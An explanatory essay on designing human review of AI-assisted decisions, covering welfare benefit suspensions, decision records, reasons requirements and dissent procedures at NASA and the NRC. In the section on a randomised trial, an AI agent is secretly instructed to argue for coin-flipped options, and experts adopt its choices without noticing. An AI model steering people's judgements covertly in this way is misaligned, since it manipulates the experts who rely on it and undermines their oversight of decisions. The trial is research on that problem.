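The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the option is true than when it is false. Suppose an over-limit figure appears in 90% of flagged files where the claimant really earned too much, and in 30% of the rest. Its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose a single jump after months of steady wages appears in 10% of the files with real excess earnings and 40% of the rest. Its weight is log 0.25, or about −1.4. The total of −0.3 slightly favours the claimant, provided the two facts are independent and both explanations were equally likely to begin with. A screen that showed only "no excess earnings" would hide how close this was.

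In the main experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for all three price levels without the prediction. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same answer as the model 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw only the evidence. The evidence-only group also scored slightly better on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence, and took no longer.

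However, when the model was right, 24% of the evidence-only group's answers differed from it, against 18% for the group that saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction still reduced the total of wrong answers followed and right answers rejected, because the model was wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a better model, hiding the prediction would reduce that total only if the model erred in more than about 24% of cases. People would probably adjust to a better model, so this threshold is rough, but the result depends heavily on the error rate the researchers chose.

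The evidence can also be misleading. For one house, it pointed clearly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. The same could happen in the arrears case. If the software treats four months' pay as one month's, it will list "earnings over the limit" as evidence for suspension. The officer would still need to see the wage records.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants each used one of five designs to decide whether a proposed theme was present in a set of 16 words. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but the three that included a recommendation led people to say a theme was present on less evidence. The evidence-only design did not significantly change how much evidence people required compared with working without AI.

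Benk and Miller measured this threshold with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to say "yes". If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts, *F* the share of false ones and *Z* the function that converts a proportion into a standard normal score, then:

- ability is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*);
- the threshold is *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

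The threshold was about 1.16 without AI and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation. For someone with a *d′* of 1, that change would raise correct acceptances from about 25% to 37%, and false ones from about 5% to 9%. With a similar shift, a benefits office would catch more real overpayments but also suspend nearly twice as many claimants who had done nothing wrong. It might not notice the change if it looked only at overall accuracy.

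Participants who knew more about the task were just as prone to the shift, but they were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about trained officers. The evidence-only design was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. If decisions at the welfare agency slowed by the same proportion, its five deciders could handle about 90 cases a day instead of 150. Le and colleagues, however, found no such slowdown.

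Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, co-wrote both of these studies. A test by other researchers was less favourable. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians had either no AI, a running summary of the evidence, or the summary followed by a recommendation. With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI, but it was also not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation.

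This was a hard setting for evaluative AI, which Miller intends for infrequent decisions with time to explore the options. The recommendation also came last, often after clinicians had answered, so the combined design worked partly as a first-judgement design. One emergency doctor said a recommendation that differed from their view was useful even when wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 ignored the recommendations.

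Showing several answers instead of one may not help much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. Splitting the question into smaller tasks, without showing the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance. The benefits officer could likewise answer "Does the high figure cover more than one month?" before choosing an outcome.

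### Who moved whom

An independent first judgement can be worth recording even if it doesn't improve the decision, because it shows what happened between the officer and the system. Here are four possible entries for cases in which the system recommended suspension:

| First judgement | Recommendation | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Suspend | Suspend | The officer adopted the system's answer |
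| Continue | Suspend | Continue | The officer kept their own answer |
| Continue | Suspend | Ask for documents | The officer compromised |
| Suspend | Suspend | Suspend | They agreed from the start |

Without the first column, an officer who abandoned a correct answer would look the same as one who had agreed with the system from the start. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common research measures of reliance on AI have the same problem, because they do not separate people who follow its output from people whose own judgement happens to match it.

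In the experiment on criminal cases, 49 of the 74 people in the judge-first group judged the last case accurately on their own, but only 32 were accurate after seeing the system's wrong assessment. Someone reading a log of only the final answers might conclude that most of the group couldn't judge testimony and send them for training. The first judgements show that most of them could, and that the system's assessment made the group less accurate.

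Recording first judgements could also have exposed the heart-sound system's failure, which most participants never noticed. Suppose physicians working alone are right about 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the system's. Their first answers would disagree with a system of 90% accuracy in about 30% of cases, and with a system that was always wrong in 75%. A hospital that tracked this disagreement rate could investigate long before its staff complained. Final answers would show the change less clearly because many physicians would already have switched to the system's answer.

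The log lets a tribunal ask a more precise question, namely why the officer wrote "continue" at 10:14 and "suspend" at 10:16 when the only new item on the screen was the recommendation. The officer may have a good answer, since a recommendation that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. In the trauma experiment, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from the right answer to a wrong one only twice after an incorrect recommendation.

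Even with this record, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice already agree (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). In the last row of the table, the recommendation may have had no effect, or it may have stopped an uncertain officer from checking further. Recording a first answer also gives the officer a position to defend. Tetlock's condition for useful accountability was that people feel no pressure to justify what they have already said, and Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which a compulsory provisional answer made people less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. An agency can reduce this pressure by treating a well-explained change of mind as good work and never using the number of changes to measure an officer's performance.

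### Keeping the first judgement independent

Hiding the recommendation is not enough if the officer can guess it. In the benefits example, a claim reaches the officer because the system flagged it, so the officer can infer that something may be wrong with the claimant's earnings. To prevent this, the agency would need to mix in claims that the system had not flagged, and remove the risk score and any label explaining why a case had stopped. Reviewing the extra claims takes deciders' time, but it may also reveal underpayments that the system does not check for.

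The AI's answer has to be independent too. In one arm of the clinical trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians assessed a case first and the AI then gave a second opinion. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the clinician's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that the assessment influenced its analysis. A second opinion influenced in this way may reassure a clinician who is wrong. It is safer to generate and store the AI's recommendation before the decider's answer enters the system, so that neither can affect the other.

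Some professionals say they already work in this order. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described forming their own view and then checking it with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." They may be right, but no one, including them, can check this without a record of what they thought before consulting the model.

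A hurried officer can also defeat the design by entering any first answer to reveal the recommendation. Asking for one line of reasons makes this harder, although it takes more time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. The welfare agency could require a first judgement whenever someone might lose their home because of a suspension, and in a random sample of other cases. Officers shouldn't know in advance which cases are in the sample, or they may save their careful reading for those.

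## The decision record: alternatives, criteria and reasons

A first judgement and a final decision show whether an officer changed their mind. A tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal also needs to know what the officer was choosing between, what they had read and why they made their choice. The decision record must contain all of this, and an officer with twelve minutes for the whole case must be able to complete it.

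### One case, two records

Here are two hypothetical records of the arrears case, in which the system recommended suspension because it had treated four months' pay as one.

| Field | A full record | An empty one |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the agency keep paying while it checks last month's earnings? | Suspend payment? |
| Evidence seen | Claim form, 12 months of wage records, two letters. No payslip on file | Case file |
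| AI output and version | "Suspend", risk score 0.91, version 3.2 | High risk |
| Alternatives | Continue, suspend, ask for documents | |
| Criteria | Guidance of 1 September 2026: suspend only if earnings exceeded £900 a month and no less harmful step would settle the matter | |
| Decision | Ask for a payslip by 3 December and keep paying until then | Suspend |
| Reasons | Wages were about £400 a month for eleven months, then £1,600. A one-off payment would explain the jump, and a payslip would show what it covered | Reviewed, agree |
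| Uncertainty | About 70% likely to be a one-off. A payslip showing £1,600 for one month's work would change my mind | |
| Reversibility | The agency can recover an overpayment. The claimant may not recover a lost tenancy | |
| Dissent | None | |
| Name | R. Hale, benefits officer | User 4417 |
| Time | 19 November 2026, opened 10:02, signed 10:14 | 19 November 2026 |

A tribunal cannot tell from the entry "Reviewed, agree" whether the officer who typed it read every page or never opened the file.

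An outsider can use the recorded question to check whether the officer decided the right issue. In *Tameside*, Lord Diplock likewise began by asking whether the minister had put the right question to himself. The question "Suspend payment?" fails this test because it already contains the system's proposal.

The list of evidence shows what the officer relied on and what they noticed was missing. If the file contains wage records that are not on the list, the officer probably worked from the system's summary. Software should generate the list from the documents it displayed, since a hurried officer might list documents they hadn't read.

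Agencies update their software, so the system may give a different answer to the same case by the time of an appeal. A generative model may give different answers on the same day. The record therefore needs to include the output the officer saw and the version number of the system that produced it. The version number can also help other claimants. Once the agency learns that version 3.2 treats every payment as one month's wages, it can search for all the suspensions that followed that version's recommendations.

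The recorded alternatives show whether the officer had a real choice. A designer can list options that no sensible person would pick, so an auditor should look at many records together. If officers never asked for documents in a thousand cases, that option may take too many extra clicks to be practical.

The agency has to set its criteria before the case arrives, and the record should show when it did so. Otherwise an officer could suspend one claimant's payment because last month's earnings were high and continue another's because the earlier months were low, even though both files show the same jump in earnings. The criteria also have to be specific enough that a decision can fail to meet them. Almost any outcome would fit an instruction to "act proportionately", but a tribunal can check a decision against the £900 limit and the duty to look for a less harmful step.

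Good reasons connect the evidence to those criteria. A quick check is whether the same words would fit another claimant's file, as a stock paragraph about protecting public funds would. A reason that cites eleven months of wages at £400 followed by one at £1,600 is specific to that claimant.

Hale has written in the uncertainty field what the payslip would need to show, so colleagues will know what to do when it arrives. Percentages also let the agency check its officers' judgement over time. If payments that officers considered 70% likely to be one-offs turn out to be one-offs only half the time, the officers are overconfident. To fill in the reversibility field, an officer has to compare the two possible mistakes. A tribunal can then ask why the officer chose a suspension knowing that it might cause the claimant to lose their home.

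The record has to name a person whom the tribunal can call, so a user number isn't enough. Recording both when the officer opened the case and when they signed is better than recording only one time, because the gap shows how long they had the case, and a gap of four seconds would need an explanation.

Recording all this for a request for a payslip takes less work than it seems, because software can fill in the evidence, the AI output, the available alternatives, the current criteria, the name and the times. The officer still has to write four or five sentences, but working out what to say in them is the hard part of the decision anyway.

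### Reasons given at the time

If an officer fills in the record months later, when the appeal arrives, it is worth much less, even if every field is complete. By then the officer has probably forgotten most of the case and knows what the claimant is complaining about, and the agency's lawyers know which reasons would win.

The 1943 Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* set a strict rule about this for American federal agencies. The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud, but refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It relied on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about the duties of people in positions of trust.

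The Supreme Court held that those rules did not go so far. The SEC also defended its order in court as a product of its own experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis, because the commission had not relied on it when it acted. The case went back to the SEC. Courts took from this the rule that they can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

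The managers gained little. The SEC reached the same result again, this time explaining it from its own experience, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947. The four years of litigation still mattered because Congress had given this judgement to the commissioners, and the second time they made it themselves instead of leaving their lawyers to supply it afterwards. The equivalent danger at the welfare agency is that an officer approves a suspension without thought and a lawyer later writes an excellent case for it.

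The rule still lets an agency elaborate on its original reasons or make a fresh decision with new ones. The Supreme Court said so in 2020, when it applied the rule to the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme protecting immigrants who had arrived as children. The government wanted to rely on a memorandum that a new Secretary of Homeland Security had written nine months after the original decision, but the Court treated most of the memorandum as a justification after the fact.

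Software can apply the logic of *Chenery* even though the ruling does not bind a British welfare agency or a bank. It can lock the record when the decision takes effect and store any later explanation separately, with its own date and author. Hale could then explain that "one-off" meant arrears or a bonus, but could not add a phone call to the employer that nobody mentioned in November.

The rule has an important limit for AI-informed decisions. American courts hold agencies to the reasons they gave but rarely question officials about their private thinking, so an official who records a respectable reason at the right time will normally pass review, even if something else persuaded them.

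### Why agreement needs a reason too

Many organisations require an explanation only from people who override the system. The UK Home Office built this requirement into its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC uses business rules, which include or exclude certain conditions, to recommend the next immigration action for officials to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention recommendations on the EU Settlement Scheme, immigration bail conditions and deportations.

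Officials who reject a recommendation from IPIC must explain why, but those who accept one need not. EIN, which publishes information on immigration law, adds that officials must both tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This seems backwards, because wrongly accepting a recommendation to deport someone is the more dangerous mistake.

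Privacy International asks what would stop officials with punishing targets from rubber-stamping IPIC's recommendations. The documents describe the tool's design, so they don't show how often this happens. The Home Office says that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next record or action to consider, and accepting some recommendations may only mean starting work on a case. Still, if the benefits agency required reasons only for overrides, its officers would have an incentive to agree. If writing reasons takes three of the twelve minutes, an officer could finish 40 cases in a six-hour day by always agreeing, but only 30 by always overriding. Privacy International objected to IPIC and a second tool, for electronic monitoring, in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025.

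Kentucky required judges to give reasons for departing from a recommendation, but the recommendation there favoured the defendant. In much of the United States, a defendant may have to pay or promise money to be released before trial. Kentucky has used some form of risk score for pretrial release decisions since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version in force from March 2011 classed defendants with 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

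Judges could ignore the score until June 2011, when House Bill 463 required them to consider it. The law also made release without a financial condition the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to Alex Albright's slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason.

Many judges initially changed their bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found in a 2018 study that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). Ashley Spalding, a policy researcher in Kentucky, also described judges overriding the tool.

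Having to give reasons for departures evidently didn't keep the judges following the default for long. Perhaps reasons that took some thought in 2011 had become stock phrases by 2016, but these figures can't confirm it. The law introduced the compulsory score, the default and the reasons requirement at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the reasons requirement contributed to the original rise or to the decline.

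Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of two other parts of the law, the score and the recommendation. A defendant with 13 points came with a lenient recommendation, but one with 14, almost the same score, did not. Using cases with and without recommendations, Albright estimated that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, beyond any effect of the score. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, because a judge who followed it can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

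An official who can agree with the system without giving a reason has the same protection. Under IPIC's rule, the recommendation replaces the official's own reasons when they accept it, but an official who rejects it has to defend that choice alone. Requiring reasons in both cases reduces the advantage of agreeing, provided that "the system recommended it" doesn't count as a reason.

Requiring reasons only for departures also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Suppose a judge sets money bail for a Black defendant and writes that he missed a court date three years ago. To test whether that was the real reason, an auditor would need to know why the judge released white defendants who had also missed a court date. Their files would not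 explain this, because the judge followed the recommendation and did not have to give a reason.

A default can still be a sensible policy. Kentucky's legislators openly chose to favour release, and people who lose their liberty have a strong claim to a reason. The benefits agency could likewise demand more evidence to suspend payments than to continue them. It should do so because suspension is the harmful outcome, and apply the same requirement whatever the software recommends.

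The remaining objection is that writing reasons takes too much time. If officers agree with the system in 120 of the 150 cases they decide each day, explaining those agreements takes six hours, one officer's entire working day. Most agreements will be correct, and bored officers will paste in the same sentence each time. An agency could reduce the burden by asking for one fact in the file that supports the decision and one that counts against it. An officer who approves the arrears suspension would then have to write about the earlier months, where the mistake is visible.

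### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Even if everyone gave reasons on time for every outcome, a tribunal would still want to know whether those reasons were the ones that led to the decision. A randomised trial published in October 2026 tested this more directly than earlier work could. It also tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

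For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the task. Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and considered a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4% enough to justify extending it. Participants used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

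On the way they had to make four choices that have no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or to compare how much each group had changed over time;
- whether the assessment should cover the full membership or only the enrolled farms;
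- whether large producers should count for more than small ones.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

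On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. Coin flips determined which side the agent took, so if it had no influence, participants would have agreed with it about half the time. Instead, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

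The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to extend or close the service. Its leaning there moved the result by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the recommendation already depended heavily on the analytical choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who had decided for themselves whether to close the service might therefore have relied on numbers largely shaped by the coin flips.

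When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's position, and participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

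These justifications were not necessarily dishonest. People persuaded by a colleague normally give the colleague's argument without naming the colleague, and an argument is no worse because it came from software. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along. But most of them would apparently have defended the other option if the coin had landed the other way, presumably with equally sensible reasons. Their justifications could therefore support the choice without explaining why they chose it over the other option.

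A tribunal needs both kinds of information. It can test a justification against the evidence wherever the officer got it, and if Hale's reasons are sound, the claimant has received a defensible decision. But if most of the agency's officers take their reasons from the software, the tribunal will learn very little about who set the policy by questioning them individually.

People hid influences on their decisions from themselves long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it and talked about the property's features, the neighbourhood and their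 own judgement. According to IT之家, experience, education, self-rated expertise and level of trust in AI didn't reliably protect Anthropic's participants either.

The agents also made serious flaws less common. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is less secure than the main result, because all 50 participants in the trial had an agent and the coin flips varied only its leanings, but the gap is very large. An organisation that removed the agents to protect its analysts' independence could end up with more seriously flawed analyses.

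A smaller study gives some reason for caution about those error rates. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience used an AI agent to complete a hiring assessment from a large American company while thinking aloud. Those who delegated most to the agent got furthest, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's output, so they got less done. The Anthropic participants were all practitioners of the relevant method, which may partly explain why so few of their analyses had serious flaws.

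The trial has several limits. It used a single task with synthetic data. Its participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic also makes the agent, though a finding that customers defer to it without noticing is unlikely to help sell it.

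The most serious limit is that the researchers instructed the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned position chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So the model had strong preferences, although this check doesn't show how strongly it would have argued for them. If many organisations use the same model, their separate analyses could agree because of those preferences rather than the evidence.

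A benefits officer faces similar choices. The officer could reasonably count a claimant's earnings in the month the money arrived, or average them over the months in which the claimant earned it. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would approve either method, but the claimant could keep or lose the benefit depending on which one the software suggested.

### What the software should keep

The trial's researchers could tell that participants had repeated the agent's arguments because they knew what the agent had argued. An agency that stores only its officers' reasons can't make that comparison. It needs a log that the software writes while the officer works, covering what appeared on the screen and when. For Hale's decision, it might contain these entries:

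| Time | Logged automatically |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Hale opens the file |
| 10:03 to 10:09 | The screen displays the wage records |
| 10:10 | Hale saves a first judgement, "ask for documents" |
| 10:11 | The screen displays "suspend" and version 3.2's explanation |
| 10:14 | Hale signs "ask for documents" |

The log supports Hale's written reasons. They refer to eleven months of wages, and the log shows that Hale had the wage records open for six minutes and reached the decision before the recommendation appeared. User 4417's log might show that the recommendation appeared at once and that the officer signed fourteen seconds later without opening the wage records. Even well-written reasons would then look doubtful, and more so if they matched the system's explanation almost word for word or if the officer had pasted them in from a chatbot.

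Long tasks done with an agent need a fuller log, because the important choices may come hours before the signature. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose "decision-action lineage", an auditable chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effects. Each stage has a minimum set of fields, and there is an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. They distinguish between a recommendation, a decision and its execution. For Greenfields, the chain would record when yield per hectare became the measure of productivity and whether the agent or the analyst proposed it.

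Transcripts can also reveal deference that participants would not report. In the trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An organisation could calculate the same two figures for its own staff to help find decisions that nobody really made, even where every signed reason reads well.

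The agent can help fill in the record's alternatives field. Turner suggests giving an AI assistant standing instructions to make its analytical choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The researchers similarly propose that agents make the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. The agent in the trial did neither, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

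Logs do not reliably show what an officer consulted. A document can be open on a screen while the officer is away from the desk, and officers who know that the software times them may leave files open on purpose. If officers consult a chatbot on their own phones, the log will not record it. Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance, and a manager may be tempted to use them to set faster targets, so the agency should restrict access to people who are reviewing decisions.

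A log shows the order of events in one case but can't prove what caused the decision. Hale might have suspected a one-off payment because of a conversation with a colleague last week. Causes are easier to see across many cases, which the agency can compare by software version using the version field. Suppose officers suspend 20% of flagged claims under version 3.2 and 35% in the month after version 3.3 replaces it, while the claims and the criteria stay much the same. Each new suspension may come with a plausible reason about the claimant's wages, but the agency should first check what changed in the software.

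## Recording dissent before the decision takes effect

In the arrears case, Hale's record listed "None" under dissent. That entry is informative only if a colleague who disagreed could have reached Hale before Hale signed. Before the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers objected in time and in writing, but their objection never reached the officials who made the decision.

The engineers worked for Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster. The forecast for the launch on 28 January 1986 was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its managers reversed this during a teleconference with NASA the evening before the launch, although the engineers were still opposed. A joint failed, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle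 Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission considered it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The objection got no further than the project managers at NASA's Marshall centre. One of them, Judson Lovingood, had understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into, and testified that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Aldrich also did not know about a launch restriction connected with O-ring damage, or that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, had waived it before six flights in a row. Several inches of readiness documents did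 not mention the problem.

Reinartz may have been sincere. According to the Commission, managers at his level believed that the shuttle could fly safely with some O-ring erosion. But people who think an objection is mistaken will usually think it isn't worth passing on, so a procedure for dissent can't leave that choice to them. The objection has to reach the person who will sign, and that person has to answer it in writing before signing. In this case, that would have meant explaining why 53°F was the wrong limit. The objection and the answer also have to stay attached to the decision, so that whoever approves the next flight sees them too.

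### Four procedures in three agencies

NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the State Department have formal procedures for dissent. The table summarises NASA's governance directive, two NRC directives and the State Department's 1998 rules.

| Procedure | Who may object | Who answers | By when | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Staff, and contractors where their contracts provide for it | The next level of management, then each level above on appeal | No fixed number of days | Not specified |
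| NRC non-concurrence | Employees who wrote, contributed to or are reviewing a document | Normally the senior executive above the person signing it | Within the document's schedule, which managers can extend | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | An office director or regional administrator, after a panel's review | Goal of 135 working days, and 77 for an appeal | No, because the agency has already adopted the position |
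| State Department Dissent Channel | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors or retired staff | The Secretary's Policy Planning Staff | Acknowledgement in two working days, reply normally in 30 to 60 | No |

Under NASA's directive (2020), amended in December 2023 with a stated expiry date of January 2025, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either fully support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. A dissenter must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, reasons and recommendations, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

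This would have given Lovingood a way past Reinartz. But the Thiokol engineers were contractors, so they could have used it only if their company's contract allowed it. NASA also has "technical authorities", specialists in engineering, safety and medicine whose funding is independent of the programmes they oversee. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), they are responsible for guiding dissents through the process.

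The directive promises "no suppression or retribution", but its description of the process includes no penalty for either. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim administrator a public letter of "formal dissent", warning about "rapid and wasteful changes" and a culture of fear (Flying, 2025). They blamed the White House for the changes, and an internal procedure that ends with the Administrator can do little about decisions made at a higher level.

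### How the NRC makes a signature wait

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Its non-concurrence process is the closest of the four to what a checkpoint needs, because it normally holds up the signature. Under the directive by NRC (2020), an employee who can't settle a disagreement informally goes through these steps:

1. The employee fills in a form with the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and any proposed alternatives. The goal is to submit it within five working days of giving notice.
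2. The employee's supervisor reads it, adds comments and signs to confirm having considered it.
3. A coordinator summarises the objection, and the employee corrects the summary until both accept it.
4. The coordinator writes what the agency did about the objection and why, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.
5. The whole package goes back to everyone reviewing the document. Anyone who had already agreed to it can withdraw their agreement.
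6. A senior executive signs the form, and only then does the document's signer sign the document.

The third step is easy to overlook, but it stops managers from answering a weaker objection than the one the employee made. The fifth step gives the employee a chance to persuade colleagues as well as the decision-maker.

The process has gaps. The agency must write an evaluation only if the employee asks for one. In a "rare circumstance", the signer can go ahead before the review ends, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. If the employee is persuaded, the official copy of the document does not show that anyone objected, although the agency keeps the form. An employee can also ask to be removed from the list of people agreeing to a document. The supervisor must then tell the signer about the disagreement, but the official copy no longer includes the employee's entry.

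When a document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form must go with it. For example, one NRC staff paper on reactor inspections tells the commissioners that staff considered an alternative view expressed through a non-concurrence.

The differing professional opinion programme is for positions that the NRC has already adopted, so it works more like an appeal. The NRC directive (2023) provides for a panel of employees who know the subject, a reasoned decision and a further appeal. If the initial review and the further appeal both took as long as the time goals allow, the employee would wait 212 working days, or about ten months.

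Some people consider these procedures too slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the NRC continue to scale its responses to the safety significance of the issue. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 the agency introduced a revision intended to significantly reduce the time each differing view takes, so the deadlines and steps may now be shorter. Scaling seems sensible, since a dispute over wording doesn't need the same review as one over a reactor's cooling system. But it depends on someone first judging the significance correctly, which did not happen at Marshall.

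### What happened to people who objected

Both NRC directives prohibit reprisals, and the one on non-concurrence adds that managers should not hold objectors accountable for delays. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), however, describes a survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before making the decision.

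People who had a bad experience may have been more willing to answer, and a poor review after an objection isn't always a punishment for it. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews. The agency's enforcement office pointed out that staff may stay silent if they merely believe they will suffer for objecting.

Many NRC staff did expect to suffer for dissenting. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinion programme, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The organisation is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but the agency also took the problem seriously. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018)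 describes a 100-page study of reprisals that the NRC circulated in January 2018. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years, wrote the study. Congress then required the NRC to report on how it was acting on the recommendations that followed.

A welfare agency that wants to know whether objecting is safe could compare the appraisals and promotions of staff who objected with those of similar colleagues over the two years after the objection. It shouldn't rely only on formal complaints, because frightened staff won't make them.

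### Fifty years of the Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent procedure grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers. The department did not fire them, and in 1971 it established a right to dissent. When it first issued instructions that November, the chair of the Open Forum, a staff association, objected that nothing required the department to act on a dissent. The following April, the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling the messages.

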